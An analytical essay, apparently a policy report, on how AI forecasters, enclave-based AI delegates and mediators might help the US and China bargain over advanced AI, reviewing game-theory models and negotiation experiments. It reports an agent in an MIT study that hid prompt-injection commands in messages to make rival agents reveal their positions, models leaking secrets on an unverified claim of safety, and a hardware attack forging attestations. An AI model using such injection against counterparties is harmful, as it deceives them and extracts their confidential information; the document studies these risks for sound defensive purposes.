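Even the people who build and test an AI model can be unsure how capable it is. The research organisation METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR gave three figures for the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol: 11.3 hours, 71 hours and more than 270 hours. It did not consider them robust, and had warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that time horizons were doubling roughly every four months. At that rate, the gap between the lowest and highest figures equals about a year and a half of progress, more than twice the longest published estimate of DeepSeek V4's lag behind American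 models.

That comparison overstates the problem for some purposes. An analyst who tests an American and a Chinese model in the same way may rank them correctly even if both scores are wrong. But a government deciding whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, or whether a deal's conditions have been met, needs an accurate score.

On 3 September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra, a later OpenAI model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the puzzles, and 99.9 per cent with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view. Some of that gap reflected private information, since OpenAI knew more than others about how to get the best out of its model. But OpenAI does not know how much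 better the model could do with better software. A deal that depended on such a test would therefore have to specify the harness as well as the score, and both sides would have to accept that someone might improve the harness the next month.

Forecasts of future systems vary even more. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts in April and May 2026, and their median date for artificial general intelligence (AGI) was 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. Its superforecasters gave 2047. In July the forecasting site Metaculus showed October 2032 for the first general AI system. The Decoder reported in May that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, estimated a roughly 60 per cent chance that an AI would build its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

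Some of this spread comes from definitions. The institute defines AGI as outperforming nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, a stricter test than the one on Metaculus. Clark also sees evidence inside Anthropic that others do not, and has a commercial interest in the subject. But most forecasters work from the same public evidence, so secrecy probably accounts for only a small part of their disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks recent results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

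### When not knowing favours restraint

Two governments that cannot tell who would win a race may both have more reason to hold back. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, examine this in a model of a moratorium, or agreed pause, on superintelligence. Each of two states either races, which carries a 15 per cent risk of losing control of the AI if it wins, or pauses to make its AI safe. A safe victory is worth 1 and losing control costs both states *C*. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability

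*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

where Δ is its lead in capability and σ measures uncertainty. When σ is close to zero, the smallest lead guarantees victory. When σ is large, the result is closer to a coin toss. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), so extra speed is worth less when σ is large. If the two states are level and the winner takes everything, the formulas give these results:

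| | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning by racing while the rival pauses | 82% | 68% |
| Smallest *C* at which a state pauses if its rival pauses | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Smallest *C* at which a state pauses even if its rival races | 8.9 | 2.2 |

If losing control is three times as bad as victory is good, each state pauses at a σ of 0.1 only if it trusts the other to pause, but at a σ of 0.2 it pauses whatever the other does. More uncertainty can also make a state less willing to pause. A state with a lead of 0.3 would pause alone at any positive *C* when σ is 0.1, but only at a *C* of about 0.2 or more when σ is 0.2, because its rival might then win by luck.

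In Roussel and colleagues' formulas, σ measures how far luck, rather than speed, decides the race. They describe it as doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas one state always wins. Real doubt about that would leave each state's choice unchanged, because if nobody could build superintelligence, racing would bring neither victory nor disaster, so the doubt would shrink the expected gains and losses alike. Roussel and colleagues only conjecture that uncertainty about who is ahead also favours a pause.

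The model comes from an unreviewed preprint, and two of its seven authors list an affiliation with the Future of Life Institute, which published a statement in 2025 calling for a ban on superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. The conclusions also depend on the assumption that pausing removes the risk entirely. The main point, that cutting corners is less tempting when there is less to gain from it, is still sound.

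### What AI forecasting could add

To help the two sides bargain, an AI forecaster would only have to bring their expectations closer together. In the example where A gives the new AI a 75 per cent chance of working and B gives it 25 per cent, no fixed division satisfies both. If a forecaster they both respected moved them to 60 and 40 per cent, they could settle on a share for A between 0.59 and 0.61, even though neither would know any better whether the new AI would work.

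The forecaster could do this by breaking a large disagreement into smaller ones that events will soon settle. Suppose one government expects AI systems to take over AI research within two years and the other expects this to take twenty. The forecaster could ask each government what it expects models to do in the next six months, find the predictions that differ most, and later report which were right. The governments could also use these predictions as conditions in a deal whose terms depend on how AI develops. An AI system could also run a test with many different harnesses and report the full range of scores, so that neither government bases its plans on one misleading number.

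An AI forecaster could not foresee a research breakthrough that depends on ideas nobody has had yet. Nobody can check its forecasts about the first superintelligence against earlier cases, because there are none. A government that starts from different beliefs can also reject the forecast as the product of its rival's assumptions, especially if the rival built the system.

A very good forecaster might even make things worse. If luck would decide the race and a system could predict the outcome, the two governments would be like the low-σ states, for which speed is most valuable and a pause is hardest to sustain. A forecast can also provoke a preventive attack, as in the earlier example of the breakthrough. The safest forecasts would concern dangers both sides fear, such as how likely a hurried developer is to lose control of its AI. If the American and Chinese governments both raised their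 estimates of that risk, both would have more reason to pause.

An experiment could show how much of the disagreement AI can remove. Researchers would pair American and Chinese analysts, give them the same evidence, and ask them to estimate the probabilities of results due within a year, such as the next models' scores on a fixed test. The analysts in each pair would then share everything they knew and explain their reasons. Any remaining disagreement would probably come from different starting beliefs. Half of the pairs would next consult an AI forecaster, and the researchers would record whether their estimates moved closer together and, once the results were in, whether they had become more accurate. The pairs could also bargain over a cash prize that depended on those results. Some could agree only to fixed shares, while others could agree to shares that varied with the results.

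Researchers could use past competition between AI developers to estimate how much luck matters. For each major milestone, they could identify which developer led beforehand in computing power and test scores, then count how often that leader got there first. If the leader nearly always did, luck matters little (σ is low), and uncertainty gives rivals little reason to hold back. If the leader was often beaten, the case for a pause is stronger, unless AI systems that improve themselves make future leads much harder to overturn.

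## AI intermediaries that keep each side's secrets

A forecaster can narrow disagreements about the future, but each government will still have secrets about its own strength and resolve. An AI intermediary would receive both sides' confidential information and propose terms without revealing it. Human mediators have long tried to do the same, and economists and political scientists have worked out how much any intermediary, human or AI, can achieve.

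### The limit on any mediator

Suppose the United States is considering selling China a batch of restricted chips for money or concessions. Only China knows what the chips are worth to it, and only the United States knows how much it would lose by selling them. Each figure is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. Both countries would gain from a sale at some price whenever China's figure is higher, which happens half the time.

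The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no procedure can make all of these deals happen. Their theorem applies when the two figures are secret and independent of each other, neither side knows in advance whether a deal is worthwhile, both are free to walk away, and no outsider adds money. A seller who would accept 0.3 has a reason to claim it needs more, and a buyer has a reason to claim it can pay less. Any procedure that removes these reasons to lie has to let some good deals fail.

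In the chip example, the best possible procedure closes a deal only when China's figure exceeds the American one by at least 1/4. A gap of size *g* occurs with density 1 − *g*, so the average gain is the integral of *g*(1 − *g*) over the gaps at which a deal closes. If every worthwhile deal went through, the integral would run from 0 to 1 and equal 1/6. Under the best procedure it runs from 1/4 to 1 and equals 9/64, or 84 per cent as much. The procedure loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile deals, but these are the ones with the smallest gains.

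A simple procedure can reach this limit. Each side writes a price in a sealed envelope and, if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the midpoint. Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson found an equilibrium of this procedure in which a seller with a loss of *c* asks for 2*c*/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with a value of *v* offers 2*v*/3 + 1/12. A seller who would accept 0.3 asks for 0.45. A buyer with a value of 0.6 offers 0.48 and gets the chips, but a buyer with a value of 0.5 offers only 0.42 and does not. An AI that promised both sides perfect secrecy could not improve on this average, because deals would still fail when each side held out for a better price.

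There are two ways around the theorem. An outsider could charge the buyer what the seller said it would lose, and pay the seller what the buyer said the chips were worth. Neither would then gain by lying, but the outsider would have to cover the difference, which on average equals the whole gain from trade. Nobody is likely to cover that difference for the United States and China. Alternatively, the intermediary could check what the two sides say.

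### Secret costs and secret strength

The theorem fits an optional trade better than a war. War always wastes something, so a bargaining range always exists. If both sides agree on A's chance of winning and only their costs of war are secret, a split in proportion to that chance is better than war for both. They can still end up fighting, because one of them may risk war to get more.

*When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?* (Fey and Ramsay, 2010) examines whether a mediator could prevent such a gamble. In a version of its example, A has a 0.4 chance of winning a war that would cost A 0.1. The war would cost B either 0.1 or 0.5, with equal probability, and only B knows which. A makes one final proposal. If A asks for 0.5, B always accepts. If A asks for 0.9, B accepts only when its cost is high, and otherwise they fight, which is worth 0.3 to A. Asking for 0.9 is therefore worth 0.6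 to A on average, so A does so and accepts a 50 per cent chance of war.

Suppose a mediator now asks B in private what war would cost it. If her report can change A's proposal, a B with a high cost will say that its cost is low, so that it has to concede only 0.5. If the report can't change the proposal, she makes no difference. Fey and Ramsay prove that in any bargaining procedure where each side can always choose war, a mediator can achieve only what the two sides could have achieved by talking to each other. This is true however many private meetings she holds and whichever side she favours.

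They also re-examined data on 688 disputes between states, which the political scientist William Dixon had used to conclude that mediation promotes peaceful settlement. When they separated mediators who only carried information from those who did more, the first group had no significant effect unless they had their own sources of information. Mediators with their own sources can help. In 1990, for example, the American official Robert Gates met Indian and Pakistani leaders during a crisis and shared US intelligence and the results of war games, which suggested that neither country would gain from a war.

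Hörner, Morelli and Squintani (2015), in *Mediation and Peace*, reached a more hopeful result for a different kind of secret. In their model, each side knows whether it is strong or weak, but not whether its opponent is. Suppose each side is strong with probability 0.6 and war destroys a fifth of the prize. If a strong side fights a weak one, the strong side expects 0.7 of the prize and the weak side expects 0.1, while equally matched sides expect 0.4 each. A strong side that doesn't know its opponent's strength then expects 0.52 from fighting, so it refuses an even split.

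The two sides could announce their strength to each other, but a weak side would bluff unless bluffing were risky. In the best arrangement the formulas allow in which both sides tell the truth, a strong side gets a 0.7 share against a weak one, two weak sides share equally, and two sides that both claim to be strong settle only one time in six. Overall, war breaks out 30 per cent of the time.

A mediator who hears each side in private can reduce this to 20 per cent. She proposes an even split to two weak sides. When one side is strong and the other weak, she proposes 0.7 for the strong side and 0.3 for the weak side two times in three, and an even split one time in three. When both are strong, she proposes an even split four times in nine and otherwise abandons the talks. A strong side that is offered an even split cannot tell whether its opponent is strong or weak. There is a one in three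 chance that the opponent is weak, so fighting is worth 1/3 × 0.7 + 2/3 × 0.4 = 0.5, the same as the mediator's offer, and the strong side accepts. If it had known its opponent was weak, it would have fought.

Hörner and colleagues' main finding is that an arbitrator who could enforce her decisions would do no better than the mediator. The arbitrator would always give a strong side facing a weak one a share of about 0.63, and the mediator reaches the same average by sometimes proposing 0.7 and sometimes 0.5. The result matters for rival states because nobody can enforce a ruling on them.

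The two papers' conclusions differ because they concern different secrets. How much B would suffer in a war does not affect what A would get by fighting, so hiding it from A cannot make A more willing to accept a given proposal. B's strength does affect what A would get, so hiding it could. A confidential intermediary could therefore help when the secret is how capable a country's AI is, but not when it is how much risk Xi or Trump would tolerate.

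| | Direct talks | Private mediator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of war | 30% | 20% |
| Average result for a strong side | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| Average result for a weak side | 0.38 | 0.42 |

As the table shows, a side that knows it is strong does slightly better in direct talks than with the mediator. A government that believes it leads in AI, as Bessent said the United States does, therefore has little reason to accept an intermediary, and one that asks for an intermediary may look weak. Two governments that did not yet know who would be ahead would both prefer the mediator, so they should agree on one early. The mediator also cuts the advantage of being strong rather than weak from 0.15 to 0.10, which slightly reduces the incentive to race for strength beforehand.

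The mediator's threat to abandon the talks is harder to believe. When both sides are strong, she knows that both would accept an even split, yet she has to walk away five times in nine to deter weak sides from bluffing. Hörner and colleagues concede that mediation may be no better than direct talks if she can't commit herself to this. A program's commitment could be more credible than a diplomat's, since both sides could read its rules and check that nobody had changed them. But in this example the talks collapse only when both sides are strong, so each side can infer from a collapse that the other is strong. They could then agree on an even split without her, and weak sides that expected this would bluff from the start. The model avoids the problem by assuming that after a collapse each side fights because it expects the other to fight.

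### Two AI delegates in a sealed computer

A mediator who cannot check what the two sides tell her has to use lotteries and threats to keep them honest. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes a sealed-computer design that lets each side's representative examine the other's secret directly. The name plays on NDA, the non-disclosure agreement that companies sign before they share confidential plans.

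Their example is an inventor who needs an investor. The invention is worth 10 with the investor's help and 4 without it. Once the inventor explains the idea, the investor can use it without paying, a problem economists call hold-up. So the inventor explains nothing and makes 4, and the investor makes nothing.

In the new design, the inventor and the investor each instruct an AI delegate, a system that negotiates on one side's behalf. Both delegates run inside a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. Before handing over anything, each side checks an attestation, which is a signed statement from the chip identifying the program running inside. The investor then gives its delegate a spending limit, and the inventor gives its delegate the whole invention. The inventor's delegate explains the idea to the investor's, the two delegates bargain over the price, and each then accepts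 or leaves. If both accept, the program sends the invention to the investor and the payment to the inventor. If either leaves, or time runs out, the program deletes everything.

Since the inventor no longer risks anything by explaining the idea, the two delegates can bargain over its full value. The deal adds 6 to what the inventor could make alone. If they split that gain equally, the inventor gets 7 and the investor gets 3.

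The delegates can make some mistakes, because the spending limit stops a confused delegate from paying too much and the inventor's delegate rejects a price that is too low. In one calculation by Stephenson and colleagues, where the value of the idea ranges from 0 to 1 and the inventor's share is 60 per cent, random pricing errors of up to 0.4 eliminate the investor's expected gain if there is no spending limit. With a limit, the investor still expects to gain with errors of up to 0.6. The calculation covers only random mistakes. A delegate that its opponent could talk into revealing its instructions would be a more serious problem.

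A delegate that can see everything is better placed to choose the right questions than a party that relies on zero-knowledge proofs, which prove one fact at a time. In the paper's example, a buyer receives proof that a machine can lift 10,000 pounds, assumes it is a forklift, and finds he has bought an elephant. A government that received proof of a rival model's test score could make a similar mistake because it might not know what else to ask.

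Schlegel and Sun apply the idea to war. They imagine each country sending a general to inspect the other's weapons, negotiate the outcome the war would have had, and then forget what he saw. No general can do this, but an AI intermediary in an enclave might. In the earlier hidden-weapon example, A's true chance of winning is 0.8 and B puts it at 0.5. The intermediary could study the weapon and A's war plans, tell both sides that A's chance is 0.8, and delete the rest. The two sides could then settle on any share for A between 0.7 and 0.9, and B would not learn how the weapon works. But B would have to trust an AI's judgement of who would win a war, and there are few wars to test that judgement on.

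Forgetting can also favour one side. Schlegel and Sun describe a buyer who offers $4,000 for a carpet while the seller asks $10,000, and each waits for the other to give in. If the buyer can make himself forget how long he has been haggling, waiting never wears him down, and the seller concedes. To get better terms, a government could build an AI delegate that forgets in the same way, so the two sides would have to agree on what the delegates may forget as well as what they must forget.

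### Computing an answer without a trusted machine

Secure multi-party computation lets two sides calculate a joint answer from secret figures without showing those figures to anyone or relying on a special chip. In 1982 the computer scientist Andrew Yao described two millionaires who want to know which of them is richer without revealing their wealth. Negotiators can start in much the same way, by asking whether the most B would concede is higher than the least A would accept.

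In one standard method, A's computer breaks the comparison into many small steps and encrypts the table of possible answers for each step. B's computer receives keys that open only the entry in each table that matches both sides' figures. It follows these entries to the final yes or no without learning what the intermediate ones mean. In January 2008, about 1,200 Danish farmers traded contracts for growing sugar beet through a related system. Three organisations ran the calculation together, and none could see an individual farmer's bid.

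The method suits simple sums and comparisons. Running a large language model this way is still far slower than running it normally, so the method would be poorly suited to a long conversation between two AI delegates. It also calculates from whatever figures the two sides enter, including false ones. As with the sealed envelopes, if A exaggerates the least it would accept, the answer may be no even though a deal was possible.

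Governments could combine the two techniques by using secure computation to find out whether their positions overlap at all, and opening an enclave only if the answer made it worthwhile. Stephenson and colleagues propose another combination, in which several companies each run an enclave and hold one piece of the encrypted secret, so that no single company can read it.

### Whether the delegates can tell that they are safe

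An AI delegate in an enclave creates value only if it shares what it knows. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether language models share information when they have evidence that they are safe. Ten models each played a seller's delegate answering an investor's questions about ten inventions, five times under each of four conditions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, also one of the ten, scored each reply from 0 (disclosed nothing) to 1 (disclosed everything).

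| What the delegate learned | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| Its instructions said it was in an enclave | 0.45 |
| The instructions said so and an attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| The instructions said so and the check failed | 0.09 |

All ten models disclosed less when the check failed, but they reacted differently when it passed. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.24 to 0.64, GPT-5.2's hardly changed, and GPT-4o disclosed about 71 per cent less than it had on the bare claim. The bare claim raised disclosure by nearly half on average, although anybody could write such a sentence into a delegate's instructions. A rival who did so might get secrets out of a delegate that was not in an enclave.

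The models were not in a real enclave, and the check was simulated. Bottazzi and Park also treat disclosure as a sign that a model believes it is safe, though a model may hold back for other reasons, such as a habit of caution about confidential material. They turned to this question after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which players negotiate alliances in private. They expected AI players with access to an enclave to form more alliances, but those players formed fewer and weaker ones.

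Part of this problem has a simple solution. An attestation is a digital signature, which ordinary software can check reliably. The government's own software could release the secrets to the delegate only if the signature is valid, so the delegate would not need to judge the evidence. The delegate would still have to act on the assurance, however, and even the models that passed the simulated check disclosed, on average, less than half of what they could have.

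Software cannot detect every false attestation, because someone with physical access to the machine may attack the hardware. In October 2025 researchers published an attack called TEE.fail, which used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read data passing between a processor and its memory. They could also recover the keys that sign attestations, and anyone who steals such a key can make an ordinary computer pass for an enclave. Intel and AMD, which make the affected processors, do not claim that their designs stop physical attacks. Two companies that rent computers from a cloud provider may accept this risk, but it is greater when one side has an intelligence service, which can break into the building where the machine is kept or could keep the machine in its own building.

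### What changes when the parties are states

American companies design the most widely used enclaves, and China would have good reason to distrust them. Washington could order a manufacturer to sign a false attestation without Beijing noticing. The United States would have the same worry about enclaves from a Chinese company. Each country could instead supply one machine, with the secret split so that neither machine could read it alone. The chipmakers would be unlikely to collude, since rival governments back them. But each government would control its own machine, so it would need to break into only the other one to read the secret. The delegates would also have to work on the split secret through secure computation, which is slow.

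The companies' incentives don't carry over to states either. Stephenson and colleagues estimate how valuable a secret can be before the companies guarding it would rather steal it. They assume that three of five providers would have to collude, that they would be caught about 4.4 per cent of the time, and that each would then lose $7.5 billion in business. On these figures, which they call somewhat ad hoc, the design protects a secret worth up to about $1 billion. Protecting a $100 billion secret would take a penalty of more than $700 billion for each provider. The methods behind a leading AI model could be worth at least $100 billion to a rival government, and no court could make that government pay such a penalty.

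A proposal can also reveal what the enclave hides. If B knows that A's chance of winning is either 0.5 or 0.8, and the intermediary proposes a share of 0.8 for A, B learns that A is strong. B does not learn why, but it can start looking for the reason. In wartime the United States kept secret even the fact that it had achieved a nuclear chain reaction, because its rivals could have inferred from that alone which line of research worked. Terms that implied an American breakthrough in AI would give Chinese researchers a similar hint. The intermediary could make its proposals less revealing, as the mediator in *Mediation and Peace* does when she offers an even split to unequal sides. But if the proposals reflect the balance of strength too little, a strong side will refuse them. A refusal also reveals information, so the two sides would have to limit the number of attempts, just as they would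 limit an auditor's questions.

A government can still lie to an intermediary that keeps its secrets. An inventor cannot exaggerate in the NDAI design because the invention itself is the evidence, and a developer could likewise load a real model into the enclave for the rival's delegate to test. But the developer could leave out its best model, a general could load plans for a weapon that nobody has built, and there is no way to load a government's resolve. In the hidden-weapon example, a weak A would gain about 0.3 by convincing the intermediary that it was strong, so it would put a lot of effort into forging the evidence.

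Lying is harder when both sides hold evidence about the same event. Suppose an American AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, and Washington said that it was an accident. The United States could give an AI intermediary the agent's instructions and records, and China could give it the power company's records of the break-in. The intermediary could compare them and report only whether they were consistent with an accident. Neither side would see the other's files, so to lie, the Americans would have to forge records that matched Chinese ones they had never seen. The comparison would give China a reason to believe the American message, which the planned incident channel alone does not. The records could still be consistent if somebody had disguised a deliberate attack as an accident from the beginning.

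A court to enforce the deal is also missing. The NDAI program can enforce a sale because it holds both the file and the payment, which are all that changes hands. It cannot deliver chips, stop a training run or remove missiles. The design therefore suits exchanges of information, such as two governments trading their tests for dangerous models, where the program releases both files or neither. Any deal about later conduct must be enforced after signing, which an enclave does not do.

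Schlegel and Sun cite the Battle of the 300 Champions, in which Sparta and Argos each picked 300 men to fight in place of their armies, as an example of avoiding a full war. But according to Herodotus, two Argives and one Spartan survived, both cities claimed victory, and the armies fought anyway. Governments that let an AI intermediary settle a dispute would likewise need to agree beforehand on what counts as a result, and once they knew the result, each would have to prefer it to fighting.

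### How to test an AI intermediary

Researchers could give pairs of negotiators secret positions and a cash prize that shrinks if they fail to agree. Some pairs would talk directly, some would use an AI intermediary that only hears their claims, and some would use one that can also check sealed evidence. In half of the pairs, the secret would be how much failure would cost them, and in the other half, how well they would do in a fight. Fey and Ramsay imply that the intermediary that only listens will make no difference when the secret is the cost of failure. Hörner and colleagues imply that it will help when the secret is fighting strength, if it can commit to walking away. If checking evidence helped much more than listening, governments should focus on verification. The researchers should also let pairs resume talks after the intermediary gives up, to see whether its threat to walk away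 stays credible.

Testing the delegates in a real enclave is awkward because outsiders cannot read the delegates' messages there. The researchers could put the scoring model in the enclave too and have the program release only the score. They could also plant false secrets whose exposure would do no harm and pay a team to try to extract them.

That team should have physical access to the machines for several months, as a government would. Two friendly bodies, such as the American and British AI institutes, could run the trial with chips from different manufacturers. If the team repeatedly recovered the planted secrets, or forged an attestation without the defenders noticing, rival states should not put any secret in an enclave if its leak would seriously harm them. They could still use enclaves to compare accident records or exchange safety tests, where a leak would do less damage.

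## What experiments show about AI help for negotiators

An AI that keeps both sides' secrets is of little use if it bargains badly or if the people it works for ignore it. Researchers have tested how well AI bargains and whether people listen to it, mostly by paying volunteers to trade for small sums. A few organisations have also tried AI on real conflicts.

### The same AI as adviser, coach and delegate

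Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Choose Your Agent*, gave negotiators Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash in three forms. They recruited 324 people online and put them in groups of three to play three trading games, one with each form, in random order. The results cover the 243 people in the 81 groups where everyone finished. The Advisor suggested each move, which the player could accept, change or ignore. The Coach commented on a move after the player drafted it. The Delegate took any turn the player handed to it, and the player could not veto its move. Players could do without the AI on any turn, and nobody knew whether the others were using it. Four of the five researchers work at Google DeepMind.

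The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each of the three players starts with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everyone, but each player has a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. Players take turns proposing swaps, three turns each, and the other two accept or refuse. Players are paid real money based on how much their chips gain in value.

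If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90 cents, each blue chip the first trades to the second creates 70 cents of value. The number of green chips given in return doesn't change this total, because a green chip is worth 50 cents to both players. Trading ten blue chips creates $7 and trading five creates $3.50, so small, cautious trades forgo value. Swapping equal numbers of chips can also forgo value. If the seller values a blue chip at 55 cents, she loses 5 cents on each one she swaps for a green chip, so she should refuse. Trading five blue chips for six green ones would gain her 25 cents and the buyer $1.50. People tend to propose equal numbers because it looks fair, so they miss trades like this.

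Zhu and colleagues scored each group by the share of the largest possible gain it captured. Human groups without AI had scored 0.537 in the earlier study.

| | Advisor | Coach | Delegate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in group score over no AI | 0.006 | 0.026 | 0.084 |
| *p*-value | 0.888 | 0.506 | 0.033 |
| *p*-value corrected for three comparisons | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| Players who would choose it again | 44% | 15% | 19% |

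The other 21 per cent wanted no AI. Players who liked the Advisor often said it left them in control. The instructions did not mention that the AI bargained better than people in simulations, so players had little reason to trust it. Those who wanted no AI had reported the least confidence in their own bargaining before the games, so they probably rejected it because they were sceptical of AI, not because they thought they could do better.

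Of the three forms of AI help that Zhu and colleagues tested, only the Delegate clearly raised the group score, and even that result is shaky. If the AI made no difference, a gap as large as the Delegate's would appear by chance about 3 per cent of the time, and the usual correction for testing three forms raises that figure to 10 per cent. Zhu and colleagues note that the Delegate also did best in two estimates for individual players, a gain of 0.028 for everyone with access to it and 0.043 after adjusting for people who never used it. These estimates add no evidence, because the first is the group gain divided by the three members of a group, and the second is the first divided by the share of players who used the Delegate, 64.6 per cent.

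The comparison with no AI isn't randomised either, since it uses groups from the earlier study. In that study, human and GPT-4o groups captured between 54 and 69 per cent of the possible gain, and less when the game had more colours. The baseline of 0.537 is at the bottom of that range. If the new games were easier than the baseline games, that would explain some of the Delegate's apparent benefit.

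### Where the good proposals went

Zhu and colleagues blame what they call a human filter between the AI's suggestions and the moves players made. Players asked the Advisor for help with 55 per cent of their proposals, and when they did, they submitted its suggestion unchanged about 71 per cent of the time. When they changed it, they made the trade smaller in 49 per cent of cases and larger in 37 per cent. The Coach had even less influence. Only 30.5 per cent of players changed an offer after its comments, and players kept to their first decision to accept or refuse a trade 96 per cent of the time.

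The suggestions they passed over were mostly better than their own ideas. This table shows the average joint gain per accepted trade, with the number of trades in brackets.

| | AI-assisted proposals | Proposals by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Advisor games | 3.20 (158) | 2.68 (157) |
| Coach games | 2.90 (157) | 2.75 (200) |
| Delegate games | 3.29 (160) | 3.11 (186) |

However, the table doesn't fit the filter explanation very well. AI-assisted trades were almost as numerous and as valuable in the Advisor games as in the Delegate games, so editing the Advisor's suggestions can't have lost much. Multiplying the averages by the number of trades gives a total about 179 higher for the Delegate games than for the Advisor games, and about 158 of that came from trades that players proposed by hand. It is unclear why players with a Delegate did better on these trades than players with an Advisor.

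Zhu and colleagues suggest that the Delegate's bolder proposals improved the whole pool of offers. Players who never used it to make a proposal captured 21.6 per cent more than players in the earlier study, and did slightly better than those who did use it (0.218 against 0.201). But this result is weaker than the group result, with a corrected *p*-value of 0.16, and the Advisor games contained just as many good AI trades without a similar benefit to people who made their own proposals. Zhu and colleagues concede that skilled bargainers may have chosen to play the Delegate games by hand. Players may also have handed over the turns on which they were stuck and kept the ones where they saw a good trade. Still, the figures show no sign that the Delegate benefited its users by exploiting everyone else.

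Two features of the experiment probably hurt the Advisor and the Coach. Players had 60 seconds for each turn and the AI took more than ten seconds to reply, which left little time to study its advice, whereas a diplomat usually has days. The players also thought they were dealing with people, and they might have been more suspicious of generous offers if they had known a machine made them.

### How AI bargains by itself

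A delegate is useful only if it bargains well. Qian and colleagues had 216 people play the chip game, then replayed the same starting positions with GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a program they wrote. The program lists every set of values the other players might have. It proposes the trade with the highest expected gain, then removes the sets that each acceptance or refusal rules out.

The program captured 74 to 80 per cent of the possible gain, depending on the number of colours. In the three-colour game, GPT-4o groups captured 62 per cent and human groups 59 per cent. Gemini 1.5 Pro did worse than people at every level of difficulty.

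GPT-4o matched people's scores but traded very differently. People mostly offered equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often gave more chips than it asked for, sometimes at a loss, and its counterparts, also GPT-4o, readily accepted. Its early trades left it without the chips it needed for better trades later. The program asked for more than it gave, and other players often refused. Each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so the experiment does not show what would happen if a generous language model bargained with a program like this one, but the language model would probably lose badly.

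The program did well partly because it had the range from which the game drew everyone's values. Washington and Beijing have no agreed list of what each side might want or be able to do. If two such programs started from different lists, as they may in a dispute over advanced AI, they could reach different conclusions just as the governments do.

In *LLM Rationalis?*, Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) had four small OpenAI models negotiate the sale of a house, with the same model playing both buyer and seller, 100 times for each model. The seller would accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer would pay no more than $235,000, and neither knew the other's limit. People who had negotiated the same sale in an earlier study typically settled at $230,000, halfway between. Two of the models typically settled at $225,000, which gave the buyer the whole $10,000 between the two limits. Sellers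 played by three of the models often revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions told them not to.

Shah and colleagues then varied how good each side's alternatives were and how urgently it needed a deal. Given full details of the house, GPT-4o-mini typically settled at $225,000 in all six variations, whichever side was stronger. GPT-4.1-nano settled at $235,000 in five and just below it in the sixth. Any price between the buyer's and seller's limits is better for both than no sale. In a dispute between states, however, the bargaining range moves with their strength, so a fixed settlement can fall outside it. In the running example, a share of 0.6 for A is a sensible deal when A's chance of winning is 0.6, but A would rather fight than accept it once that chance reaches 0.8.

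Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, too narrow a sample to support their conclusion that better models do not negotiate better, and much stronger models have appeared since. Results also depend on how people set a model up. Qian and colleagues tried Gemini 2.5 Flash in the chip game and dropped it because it could not reliably propose valid trades. With more careful instructions, the same model scored 0.595 in Zhu and colleagues' simulations, against 0.537 for people.

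### Friendly agents and hackers

In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) at MIT studied the effect of instructions on a much larger scale. They invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for an AI negotiator. The negotiators all ran on GPT-4o-mini, and each bargained with all the others, for about 120,000 negotiations in total. They haggled over the price of a chair and bargained as landlord and tenant or as recruiter and job candidate. In the rental and job negotiations, each side cared more about some terms than others, so both could gain by trading concessions.

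Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals, and in the two cases with several terms they earned more as a result. They got less from each deal than colder agents did. Agents with assertive instructions got more from each deal, but the two sides together gained less. This evidence is correlational, and people who wrote friendly instructions may have written better instructions in other ways. It still fits the bargaining theory, in which holding out for a larger share puts the deal at risk.

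The agent that claimed the most value cheated by hiding commands in its messages that made opposing agents reveal their negotiating positions, a trick called prompt injection. It then pressed them for better terms. Its author worked for a company that sells AI negotiation systems. The other agents rated it among the worst 4 per cent to deal with, which ruined its overall score. The overall winner told their agent to prepare at length, by ranking its goals, setting its limits and guessing the other side's, and to stop opponents from reading these notes. That agent reached a deal in 81 per cent of its negotiations and came near the top on value created, value claimed and its counterparts' satisfaction.

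Concern for its reputation might not stop a state from using prompt injection, since an intelligence service could do it without getting caught. A government should therefore assume that its AI delegate may reveal whatever it knows, and withhold its true negotiating limits from the delegate unless it can reliably protect them.

AI opponents' opinions of an agent are only a rough guide to human ones. Vaccaro and colleagues also had 259 people bargain with the agents. People's ratings had a correlation of 0.54 with those from AI counterparts, so one accounts for only about 30 per cent of the variation in the other. In September 2026, two of the same researchers, Vaccaro and Curhan, wrote in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* that the evidence on whether findings carry over between human and AI counterparts is mixed. They propose giving otherwise identical agents set levels of warmth and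 dominance and testing them against both people and AI counterparts, which would also show whether friendliness itself causes more deals.

### Drafting words that a group can accept

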